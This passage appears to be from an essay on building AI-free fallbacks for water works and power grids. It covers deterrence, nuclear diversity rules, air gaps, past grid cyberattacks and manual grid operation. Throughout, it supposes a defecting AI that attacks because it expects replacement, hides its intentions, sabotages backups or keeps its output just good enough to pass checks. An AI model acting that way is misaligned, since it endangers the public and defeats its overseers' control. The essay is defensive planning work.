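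An AI is hardest to deter when it has nothing to gain by waiting. Suppose the developer plans to replace this AI next month with a model that has different goals. Obedience might then be worth only 0.05, and the AI attacks with or without the fallback. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems expecting replacement may take large risks. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a related case, in which a misaligned AI can preserve its goals in a successor only by secretly solving the alignment problem for itself, and may rationally decide to flee if that is too hard.

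Because q is the AI's own estimate, a fallback deters an attack only if it changes what the AI believes. The AI has to know about the fallback, but then it knows what to sabotage first. It must also believe that people would use the fallback. An overconfident AI may still attack and do a great deal of damage before it loses.

A fallback also deters only an AI that plans far enough ahead to consider it. Nothing about the agents that broke into Hugging Face suggests that a reserve of chlorine would have deterred them. An AI that does plan ahead may wait for people to neglect the fallback, so the deterrent lasts only while the manual switches work and people know how to use them.

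### Would a superintelligence win anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would say that all this underestimates the opponent. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at practically everything. In their view, it would hide its intentions until it expected to win, look for whatever the defenders had overlooked, and might use technology they had never imagined. Yudkowsky has long compared this to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be sure the program will win without knowing which moves it will play.

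If they are right, deterrence fails because q is close to 1 with or without a fallback. Being willing to switch off the AI doesn't help either, because the superintelligence would give no cause for alarm until switching it off was useless.

Several researchers at RAND reply that the laws of physics and mathematics would limit even a superintelligent computer. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon set out to identify such limits in a 2025 working paper. Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on that work in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no signals leak out, and switch to stronger encryption.

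In the end they use a one-time pad. Alice combines each letter of her message with a random letter from a list that only she and Bob have, and which they use only once. An intercepted five-letter word could stand for any five letters with equal probability. AIvan can't work out the message by thinking harder, because the intercepted text contains no information about it except its length.

AIvan could still try to talk Bob into handing over the list. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that defenders can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had a one-in-five chance of persuading each of three officials, and they decided independently, it would persuade all three less than 1% of the time. Any official who refused could raise the alarm. The two researchers hypothesize that such measures could slow an attacker down, force it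 to use more resources and expose it, but they do not promise perfect containment.

The blog post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that this is too hopeful, though it still favors trying. Human attackers have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm reached machines with no internet connection and damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Defenders would also have to keep re-examining their security, which may take years, while an AI's abilities might grow much faster.

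Physical limits may help someone defending a waterworks more than cryptography would, because they apply to everything an attacker does. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that a superintelligence would still need time, energy and materials to build anything, and would have to wait for the results of real experiments. These constraints matter for pathogens and robots, which somebody has to make and test. But they also caution that theoretical limits are often too loose to rule out useful shortcuts.

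AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can predict some important events, because tiny uncertainties grow until they make the forecast useless. In one kind of pinball, each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so an error the width of an atom would exceed two centimeters after twelve collisions. An AI planning a takeover would face similar surprises from billions of people. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts this limit but argues that it wouldn't save humanity. That seems right as far as it goes, since a good pinball player can't predict the twelfth bounce either but still beats a beginner by reacting to each one.

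The RAND argument is strongest where an attacker has no way around the protected point. However clever an AI is, it cannot send a false command to a float valve that has no computer in it. The argument is much weaker where other routes exist, and a superintelligence would have many, such as bribing the valve's inspector or poisoning the river upstream. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis deserves testing, but they have not shown that a whole society could defend itself this way. Nor have Yudkowsky and Soares shown that every defense would fail, and their argument applies much less strongly to an AI that is strong in some respects and clumsy in others.

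If no fallback could hold against a superintelligence, the obvious course is to wait until one can be built safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international halt to dangerous AI advances. The agreement would let people keep using AI applications that are safe today. The water works could therefore keep its pump scheduler, but it would still need a way to run the pumps without it.

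## How is a backup built so that it does not fail with the main system?

The hand switches at the water works are a reliable backup only if they can start the pumps without the computer. On much modern equipment, a button marked "manual" sends a request to a computer, which then starts the pump. If the AI scheduler has corrupted that computer, the button does nothing. An older kind of switch closes the circuit to the motor directly and works whatever the computer is doing. The two kinds look much the same, so a utility that has never traced the cables may not know which it has.

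### Separation and diversity

Engineers usually start by giving the backup its own room, cables, power supply and network. This separation stops problems such as a fire or a network intrusion from spreading between the two systems. It doesn't protect against a flaw built into both, because two identical controllers will make the same mistake when they get the same input, even if they are in different buildings.

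To avoid shared flaws, engineers make the backup different from the main system, ideally by using a different physical principle. American reactors must have two independent means of controlling the chain reaction, based on different design principles, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One must use control rods. In many reactors the other is boron dissolved in the cooling water, and whatever jams the rods is unlikely to stop boron from absorbing neutrons.

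Diversity still doesn't protect against errors in a shared specification. If the specification gives the wrong maximum pressure, two very different systems will both allow that pressure. Independent teams also tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, as Knight and Leveson's 27 students did.

### Hardwired controls, one-way links and air gaps

A hardwired control connects the switch to the motor or valve through plain wires and relays, with no software in between, so no network command or faulty update can block it. But an AI that controls the screens could show an operator false readings and trick them into turning off a pump the city needs. The switch should therefore have an analog gauge beside it. In a common type of pressure gauge, water pushes into a curved metal tube, which straightens slightly and moves a needle. Nobody can falsify that reading over a network, though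 someone with physical access to the gauge could. A hardwired pump also still needs electricity, so it will stop if the power fails.

A one-way data link typically consists of an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. If the water works puts the light source on the control side, pump readings can reach the AI scheduler but nothing can come back along the fiber, which blocks intrusion through that link. The scheduler still produces timetables, and an operator enters them by hand, so a harmful timetable gets through if nobody checks it. The outgoing readings also reveal the plant's operation in detail. The link is of little use if the pump vendor has a second, two-way connection for maintenance.

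An air gap, which is the absence of any network connection, removes the link. People can still carry laptops, software updates and replacement parts across it, and AI may have helped make some of these. Stuxnet had crossed an air gap by 2010. An air gap is also inconvenient because engineers have to drive to the site to see a reading, so sooner or later somebody will want to add a connection.

### What the nuclear regulator requires

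The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem longer and more formally than almost any other. A reactor's protection system shuts down the chain reaction and starts emergency cooling when measurements go out of range. Its redundant channels keep one broken sensor or relay from disabling it. Analog channels mostly wear out one at a time, but digital channels may all run the same software, so one hidden defect could disable all of them in the same emergency.

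The NRC guide warns that, apart from a few simple designs, nobody can fully test digital systems or know all the ways they might fail. Redundant channels may fail together if they have identical requirements or designs, run copies of the same software, or depend on one another in ways nobody has identified. The staff also say that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such a failure is, but they can still ask what would happen to the plant if it occurred.

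The NRC's commissioners set the basic policy in 1993. *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* required applicants to analyze each postulated common-mode failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or an adequate substitute function, with documented reasons why the same failure was unlikely to disable the backup too.

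The policy also required displays and controls in the main control room that were independent of the safety computers and different from them. Operators could use these to start whole safety systems by hand and monitor key measurements. The NRC's staff had wanted the controls to be hardwired and safety grade, meaning that they met the strictest quality standards. The commissioners dropped the safety-grade requirement and reduced the hardwiring requirement to general guidance, to be weighed case by case.

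The current guide gives examples of what operators must be able to do by hand at an ordinary reactor: control the chain reaction, remove heat from the core, keep enough coolant in the reactor, and isolate and protect the containment building. Under the guide, the manual controls should connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything the software failure could affect. The "manual" button at the water works may not be connected this way. The applicant must also show that people can carry out the actions reliably and in time, with written procedures and training.

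### How the policy changed

In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners gave applicants more ways to comply. Applicants can now argue from risk estimates, and they no longer need a diverse backup if they show that other design measures deal with the failure or that the failure adds very little risk. Manual controls in the main control room remain the default, but an applicant may propose something else if the plant is equally safe. *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) shows that the commissioners added this last option when they edited the staff's proposal.

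A failure counts as adding very little risk if it raises the chance of core damage by less than one in a million per year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million. Since nobody knows how likely the software is to fail, the applicant can assume that it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain pipe break occurs once in 10,000 years and that operators using other equipment fail to cope with it one time in 200. Even if the software always fails, the added risk of core damage is 1/10,000 × 1/200, or one in two million per year, which is below the core damage limit. If the software were needed once every ten years instead, the added risk with the same operators would be 500 times the limit, and the plant would need a more reliable backup.

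A water utility could use this method even if it cannot estimate how likely its AI is to defect. It would assume that the AI has defected and work out whether the remaining equipment and people could keep the water safe. An applicant to the NRC may instead use a probability below one if it has a sound technical basis, but nobody currently has such a basis for AI defection.

However, the policy was not written with a hostile AI in mind. The guide defines common-cause failure as the result of a hidden design defect, whereas a hostile AI could look for a way around the backup. Security is covered mainly by separate guidance, under which safety systems should have no electronic path for unauthorized access. NRC staff would accept a one-way hardware device as one means of achieving this.

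At the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the diverse backup to the new digital safety system is also a computer. In January the NRC (2026) announced that Limerick would be the first operating plant with permission to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Scott Schumacher, an engineer on the project, lists a separate Diverse Protection System among the changes in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (2024). This backup runs on Ovation, the plant's distributed control system. Ovation will also run new automated aids for the operators, which the license amendments in NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) allow.

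Using two different digital platforms is a sensible way to address the policy's concern, because they are unlikely to contain the same accidental bug. It would protect less well against an AI that could find a different bug in each. This doesn't make Limerick unsafe, but "diverse" in a nuclear license doesn't necessarily mean analog, so a utility that wants protection from AI should require more than a "diverse" backup.

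### The case against diversity

Some of the NRC's advisers thought its staff favored diversity too much. J. Ernest Wilkins Jr., who chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote to the head of the NRC that the argument for diversity had a solid core, but that the committee couldn't recall anyone quantifying it further. A diverse backup is nearly always less reliable than the primary system, since otherwise the plant would have made it the primary. Wilkins (1994), *Diversity*, gives the farcical example of an elevator that hangs from a steel cable with a Manila rope as backup. Diversity also requires more spare parts, manuals and training, and in an emergency the plant staff have to use equipment they hardly know.

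Wilkins is right that diversity has drawbacks, but it can be worthwhile even when they are large. With the numbers from the beta-factor example, a diverse backup could fail ten times as often as an identical one and still give slightly better protection. Wilkins's point about training is harder to answer, because a hand switch that nobody has used for five years may well fail more than one time in ten.

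The letter also warns that few situations are more dangerous than two equally credible instruments that disagree. At the water works, the AI's screen might show a full tank while the analog gauge shows it half empty. Somebody should decide in advance which one the operators will believe. If they suspect the AI, they should believe the gauge, provided a technician checks it regularly.

### Chemical plants that shut down by themselves

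Many chemical plants have an automatic version of the same idea, called a safety-instrumented system. Its sensors, logic unit and valves are separate from those of the ordinary control system. If the pressure in a reactor vessel passes a fixed limit, the safety system cuts off the feed, whatever the control software is commanding. Designers commonly arrange the valves so that electricity or compressed air holds them in the running position and a spring moves them to the safe one. Cutting the power therefore shuts the plant down instead of disabling its protection.

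Safety functions that don't rely on AI let operators give an AI a good deal of control without trusting it completely. At a JSR chemical plant in Japan, an AI system ran a distillation column for 35 days, with the usual safety layers still in place to shut things down. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

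Suppose a control system lets the pressure get dangerously high once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. This assumes the dangerous pressure arises by chance, but an AI that controlled the plant could cause it on purpose, and much more often. Each shutdown would bring engineers to investigate, though, so the AI might not get many attempts.

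Most modern safety systems are themselves computers. In 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion, but the intruders had reached the equipment meant to work when everything else failed. Chemical plants therefore also have purely mechanical protection, such as a relief valve that a spring holds closed until the pressure overcomes the spring.

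A safety system of this kind protects people from an explosion by stopping the plant, which is fine if society can wait for the product. The water works can't just stop, because a city without water isn't safe. The works needs both a float switch that cuts the pump before a tank overflows and the hand switches to start the pump again.

### Engineering the worst outcomes out of digital reach

Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, a method from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the worst outcomes instead of the computers. A utility's staff identify the few functions that must not fail, trace exactly how the plant delivers them, and look for ways digital commands could cause a catastrophe. Then they change the physical equipment so that no command can have that effect. Steffenson writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing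 past it* that the aim is to limit the consequences of an attack, however sophisticated, without disconnecting everything.

One of the worst outcomes at the water works is a main that bursts because a large valve closed too fast. The works could fit gears that make the valve take several minutes to close, even at full motor speed. The AI could still close the valve at the wrong time, but it couldn't burst the main that way, and operators would have time to disconnect the AI.

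Another bad outcome is too much chlorine. Suppose the works normally adds 80 kilograms a day to its 40,000 cubic meters of water, or 2 milligrams per liter. If its dosing pump can't physically deliver more than 160 kilograms a day, the AI can't push the level above 4 milligrams per liter, which is the US limit for drinking water. But a physical limit is safe only under the conditions it was designed for, and the fallback changes those conditions. In an emergency the works may supply only 10,000 cubic meters a day, and the same pump at full speed would then produce 16 milligrams per liter. So the engineers also need a smaller pump for emergencies and a way to lock out the large one.

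Steffenson, who manages research in this area at the laboratory, also argues that redesign is becoming more competitive as utilities spend more on monitoring and incident response, which seems plausible, though the article gives no figures. The method is also less useful against subtle sabotage, because engineers can rule out a burst main or a poisoned supply but can't build a mechanical stop for each of the many small ways to run a plant badly.

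### Why AI hacking strengthens the case for physical barriers

Software barriers such as passwords and firewalls work as long as attackers can't quickly find a mistake in them, and AI systems are getting very good at finding mistakes. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model never did, and the institute had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute and a security firm built the network over five months, and that the median run by the newer of the two models took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

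The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. They are less reassuring for the water works, because its AI defender already has legitimate access to the network, which is a bigger head start than any setup error. If the defender defects, the security team may have been relying on it to raise the alarm.

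There is some evidence about industrial equipment as well as company networks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models achieved every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

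These results show that good software barriers can be broken cheaply, but they don't show that physical barriers hold. A physical barrier is preferable because its protection doesn't depend on millions of lines of code being free of mistakes. A better hacker can find a firewall flaw that everyone else missed, but can't send a message back along a fiber that has no light source at the receiving end. Attackers would have to go around the barrier or get a person to remove it.

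### How shared dependencies undo a backup

A backup with its own software, wiring and physical principle can still fail because it depends on something nobody thought of as part of the system. In July 2022, an error during an upgrade brought down the core network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. Rogers mobile phones and home connections both ran through that core, so a household with both could not use one as a backup for the other. Debit card payments failed across the country because the payment network also depended on Rogers.

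The engineers repairing the network were cut off too. The connections they used to manage the equipment depended on the failed core, and many carried Rogers phones, so at first they struggled to reach one another. They needed about 14 hours to identify the cause.

During the Rogers outage, many phones couldn't reach 911 because the company's radio towers were still switched on. A mobile phone that can't find its own network can usually call 911 through a competitor's, but these phones stayed connected to the Rogers towers and never tried another network. More calls might have gone through if the towers had shut down too. The backup controls at the water works could fail to take over for the same reason if they start only when the main computer stops responding. A computer that an AI has corrupted may keep responding normally, so people need to be able to force the switch to the backup.

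Facebook had a similar failure in October 2021, when a maintenance command disconnected its data centers from one another and then from the internet. A program was supposed to block such commands, but it had a bug. The outage also disabled many of the internal tools engineers needed to fix it, so the company sent people to the data centers. Strict physical security there slowed them down, and some employees elsewhere reported that their badges no longer opened office doors. Restoring service took about six hours.

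Neither case involved sabotage, but an AI trying to disable a fallback would not have to rely on chance. At the water works, the hand switches may be properly hardwired, but the crew has to get through an electronic gate that the AI network defender controls. The dispatcher calls them over an internet telephone system on the same network. The pumps and the AI's servers share one electricity supply, and the emergency generator may not start without a signal from a computer. Ordinary keys, a few two-way radios and a generator with a hand-operated starter would remove most of these dependencies at little cost.

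Staff are harder to duplicate than equipment. If six pumping stations each need someone at the switches and the night shift has four people, two stations will stand idle no matter how good their wiring is. If one technician calibrates both the digital sensors and the analog gauges with the same faulty test instrument, both will show the same wrong readings.

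## Can a power grid be run without its computers?

The water works can keep pumping with a hand-started generator until the fuel runs out. After that its pumps need the grid, so the city's water supply depends on whether the power company can run the grid without its computers.

Most of the computers in a power grid have nothing to do with AI. Utilities used ordinary automation for decades before machine learning, and a company that switches off an AI dispatcher can normally go back to that automation and keep using its screens. If the AI could change settings in the control system and may have corrupted it, the company has to fall back further, to people with telephones. Running a grid by telephone is much harder, but it may be the only option until engineers have rebuilt the control system.

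### What a control room does every minute

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to match customers' use from second to second. If they produce too little, they all slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles per second (50 in Europe). Each generator has a governor, a device that reacts within seconds by letting in more steam, gas or water. A control-room computer then corrects the remaining error by sending the power plants new output targets every few seconds.

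Operators in the control room also monitor the lines. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree and short-circuit. SCADA brings in readings from the substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. The energy management system (EMS), the control room's main software, uses them to estimate the state of the whole network. Every few minutes it tests what would happen if any one line or generator failed. If a failure would overload something else, the operators shift the flows in advance by changing how much power the plants produce or by opening and closing breakers, the large switches that connect the lines.

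Without its computers, a utility sends people to the substations to read the meters and phone in the numbers. An operator marks up a paper diagram and gives switching orders by voice. Frequency is easier to manage than line flows, because any power plant can read it from its own instruments and the governors work without the control room. Line readings take more effort because substation meters generally show amperes and operators think in megawatts, so somebody has to convert them. A 138-kilovolt line carrying 400 amperes delivers about √3 × 138,000 × 400, or 96 million volt-amperes, which is roughly 96 megawatts.

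Nobody can repeat the failure test by hand every few minutes for hundreds of lines, so operators leave wide safety margins instead. Suppose two parallel lines feed a city and each can carry 500 megawatts. The total must stay below 500 so that either line could carry everything if the other failed. Operators working from hour-old readings might hold it to 350. If the city's demand is 450, they have to cut off customers using 100 megawatts, probably by rotating outages among districts while hospitals and water pumps stay on.

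Even a grid run by hand relies on thousands of small computers. Protective relays detect a short circuit and open the nearest breakers within a fraction of a second, which no person could do, and many of them are now digital. The utility therefore needs some reason to trust these digital relays.

### Restarting a dead grid

If the whole grid goes down, operators have to restart it from generators that need no outside electricity, which is called a black start. Most large power plants can't start this way, because their pumps and fans need power before the plant can produce any.

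The operators first find out what is still working and open breakers across the dead network, so that the first generator doesn't have to feed a whole region at once. They agree on a strategy with the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across several companies. Staff at a black-start plant, often a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with its own small diesel engine, then bring a generator up to speed and wait for the order to connect it.

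When ordered, crews close breakers one by one along a cranking path, a planned route of lines to a larger plant. They connect a few customers along the way because a generator needs some load to run steadily. The larger plant uses this power to start its pumps and fans, then begins generating. This creates an electrical island, a small live grid in which one generator holds the frequency steady. Early priorities for its power include nuclear plants, which need outside electricity for safety, and the compressors that push gas to other power plants.

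The operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. A common rule of thumb limits each block to about 5% of the generating capacity already running, since a bigger jump could lower the grid's frequency and make the generators shut off. Districts that have been without power for hours also draw much more than usual at first, because their refrigerators and heaters all start at once.

Finally, specially trained staff join the islands together. They wait until the voltages and frequencies on both sides match and the two waves are in step, then close the breaker between them. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage generators.

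By a rough calculation, an island that adds 5% to its load at each step needs about 62 steps to grow from 100 megawatts to 2,000. That takes about two hours with remote switching, at two minutes a step, and more than ten hours by telephone, at ten minutes a step, because operators have to call several crews each time. The calculation leaves out the hours that large plants need to warm up, and it covers only one island, though real operators would build several at once.

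### What eight utilities expected

In 2017, FERC, the US agency that regulates interstate power transmission, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, studied restoring power without SCADA. They visited eight organizations that had volunteered and asked each to imagine a blackout in which it had also lost SCADA or its energy management system.

All eight organizations said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly and with many more people. They expected to lose remote switching, live readings, and the software that estimates the state of the network and tests for failures. That software is no use in the first hours, when there is no live network to analyze, but its loss would matter later, when the islands grow and join. One organization was planning an offline model of the grid that engineers would update every few hours with readings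 from the field.

If a cyberattack had knocked out the grid's remote monitoring and control system (SCADA) and nobody was sure the danger had passed, grid operators might leave separately powered sections of the grid, called islands, disconnected from each other so that a second failure would black out only one of them. A utility that suspects its AI could sensibly do the same.

Without SCADA, nearly everything depends on people talking to one another. All eight had several ways to do this, and those that used SCADA owned their backup radio systems. They worried that mobile networks would be overloaded, and that satellite phones would lack capacity and have a delay that makes conversation awkward.

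Backup power was a weaker point. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight participants expected a full restoration after a widespread blackout to take more than a day, even with SCADA working. Some had installed generators at every substation on their restoration paths. One pointed out that fuel trucks fill up from pumps that need electricity and may be parked behind electric garage doors.

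In the control room, some utilities would have "pinners" track the state of the grid with colored pins on a paper diagram. Most would still need a computer to calculate each island's spare generating capacity on a spreadsheet, but a spreadsheet on a disconnected laptop is far easier to check than a control system. Many substations have a cot or two, but few have enough food, water or toilets for staff to stay long.

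Most of the eight organizations had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises. Their confidence therefore rested on plans and experience with storms, and FERC and NERC did not test it. FERC and NERC had picked organizations they considered competent, many of which had been through blackouts or hurricanes, so the average utility is probably less well prepared.

### Ukraine, December 2015

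Crews in Ukraine had already done part of this during a real attack. On December 23, 2015, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian state hackers broke into three regional distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). About 225,000 customers lost power.

The intruders had stolen passwords and used the companies' own remote access and control software to give the orders. They then wiped computers, disabled the devices that carry commands to substations, and scheduled the servers' backup power to switch off. In one case they also flooded a call center with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

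A defecting AI with access to the controls could do much the same, and operators would again see harmful but valid commands arriving through the proper channels. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends that contingency plans assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. The agency had human hackers in mind, but the advice is also good for AI.

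According to SANS, a security training organization, field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. They restored all service within three to six hours, while the SCADA systems used to control the grid remotely were still infected. Two months later the companies were still operating under constraints.

The manual restoration succeeded, but under fairly easy conditions. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the country's power system as low, because the outage was short and hit a small share of customers. The attack was also confined to local distribution. The national grid stayed up, so crews only had to reconnect customers to a live supply and didn't need a black start. SANS warns that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts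 of their systems this way.

The attack also influenced American law. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, and Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill. It set up a two-year pilot program in which the national laboratories would study ways to isolate the most critical grid equipment, such as using analog and nondigital controls. Participation was voluntary, and the act doesn't require utilities to install analog controls or keep the ones they have.

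### Poland, December 2025

A decade later, on December 29, 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that supply both heat and electricity. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, calls it the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, but the farms kept generating power. The attackers could have done worse with the access they had. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* concludes that even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. But The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes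 a senior minister who said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people.

At the larger heat plant, security software detected the attackers' data-wiping program and blocked it. Turning off automated defenses carries a risk, since people working without them might not have caught the program in time.

The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how the attackers got in. They started from a wind farm and crossed a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to reach its sites. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The wind farm and the heat plant had no other connection, so neither was likely to have listed the network as a shared dependency.

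The attackers stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, and locked them with new passwords. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. Staff began this work about two hours after the attackers' first actions that morning, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat.

The staff recovered quickly because they had usable copies of the programs, not because they ran the turbine by hand. If an AI had maintained those backups and tampered with them, reloading them would have restored the sabotage. The plant also thought contractors doing maintenance at the time had caused the shutdown by mistake, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. An AI that sabotaged a single plant on an ordinary day might not arouse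 the same suspicion.

### Cutting the grid's control systems off for three months

Several governments now want utilities to be able to disconnect their control systems and keep working. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *CI Fortify*, which asked operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to isolate their vital operational technology from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. It also asked them to prepare to rebuild those systems quickly from clean offline copies. The directorate says operators will probably have to do by hand any automated process that crosses the boundary between the isolated systems and other networks.

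CISA launched an American version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for isolated operation lasting "weeks to months" and tells operators to assume that telephone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the control network. CISA had begun pilot assessments of individual operators, but its regional offices, which are central to this work, had lost many staff. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), CISA's Matthew Rogers says the initiative is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. The law firm Crowell notes in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that CISA wants operators to practice switching to manual operation in drills as well as write down the procedure.

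In July the two agencies and their partners published joint advice on how to isolate a system, which CISA (2026) announced in a bulletin. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice on isolation has six steps. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. Second, it lists the customers who most depend on that service, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a minimum level of service for them, for example in megawatts. Third, it groups its equipment by importance and exposure. Fourth, it maps every connection to the vital systems, including the ones vendors use for maintenance. Fifth, it builds points where staff can physically cut those connections. Finally, it writes and tests a plan for cutting them.

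The advice illustrates such a plan with a fictional transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between office and control networks, drops its less important links to other utilities, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. It decides in advance what will trigger each stage. The agencies recommend testing all the vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies between them. They also accept that a company with widely scattered sites may have to use a telephone company's lines. They say it should then encrypt everything and treat the lines as hostile.

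The agencies designed CI Fortify against foreign hackers, and it covers only part of the AI problem. Isolation would cut off an AI that runs in a vendor's data center, so a utility that can work in isolation for three months can also work that long without that AI. But an AI on a server inside the boundary would stay connected to the breakers, while the utility would be cut off from outside help. A utility that wants an AI-free fallback therefore needs a further stage in its plan for switching off every AI inside the boundary.

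### How many people it takes

Three months of manual operation also needs far more people than a few hours of it. Suppose a company has 200 key substations and wants two people in each at all times. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. The company needs

200 substations × 2 posts × 5 people = 2,000 people

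For an emergency of a few days, it could cover each post with two people on 12-hour shifts, which most of FERC's participants would use, and would need only 800 people. But that is an 84-hour week, which people can't keep up for three months.

The company could also staff fewer substations. One participant in the FERC study had divided its substations into bases with crews around the clock, substations those crews would inspect on fixed routes, and substations they would visit only when necessary. With two people at each of 40 bases and 30 two-person crews on the road, the imaginary company would have 140 posts to fill and need 700 people. But its readings would be older and its switching slower, so it would need wider safety margins and have to cut off more customers.

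People also have to answer the phones to collect readings that SCADA gathers in seconds. If each of the 200 substations calls in once an hour for three minutes, that is 600 minutes of calls every hour, enough to keep ten people on the phone without a break.

Few utilities have 2,000 spare people who know how to work in a substation. The organizations FERC visited planned to borrow line workers and construction crews, who would need some training even to read the meters. This works for a while, but if it lasted three months, those people wouldn't be repairing lines during that time.

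### What governments advise about AI in control systems

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from five other countries, have published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, to set thresholds for reverting when the AI performs badly, and to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decisions. The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

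Much of this would help against a defecting AI. Negotiating the right to disable AI features, as the guidance recommends, would at least let operators turn them off. Staff trained to check an AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear, could catch false readings. But the agencies were mainly concerned with AI that makes mistakes or that hackers manipulate. A performance threshold catches a system whose output gets worse, but a competent saboteur would keep its output just good enough to pass.

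The guidance also suggests asking whether vendors' AI can run on the utility's own premises without constant internet access. Running it there protects the utility's data and keeps the AI available during an outage. But it also puts the AI inside the boundary that CI Fortify tells operators to seal, so a utility that follows both sets of advice could cut itself off from outside networks with the system it trusts least still running inside. The utility can avoid this by putting the AI on a separate server that staff can turn off or unplug from the network without disturbing anything else.

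### Solar farms and batteries

Manual methods of running a grid developed around large spinning generators. An operator at a dam can watch a frequency meter and adjust the flow of water, and has time to react because the heavy rotor slows gradually when load is added. Solar panels and batteries have no rotor. They connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that switch current on and off thousands of times a second to produce a smooth alternating wave. Software controls the switching, which is too fast for anyone to do by hand.

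However, inverters don't need AI, so a fallback without AI can include solar power as long as the utility trusts the inverters' software. The Australian directorate advises keeping clean copies of software offline for all vital systems, and this matters more for solar power than for a dam.

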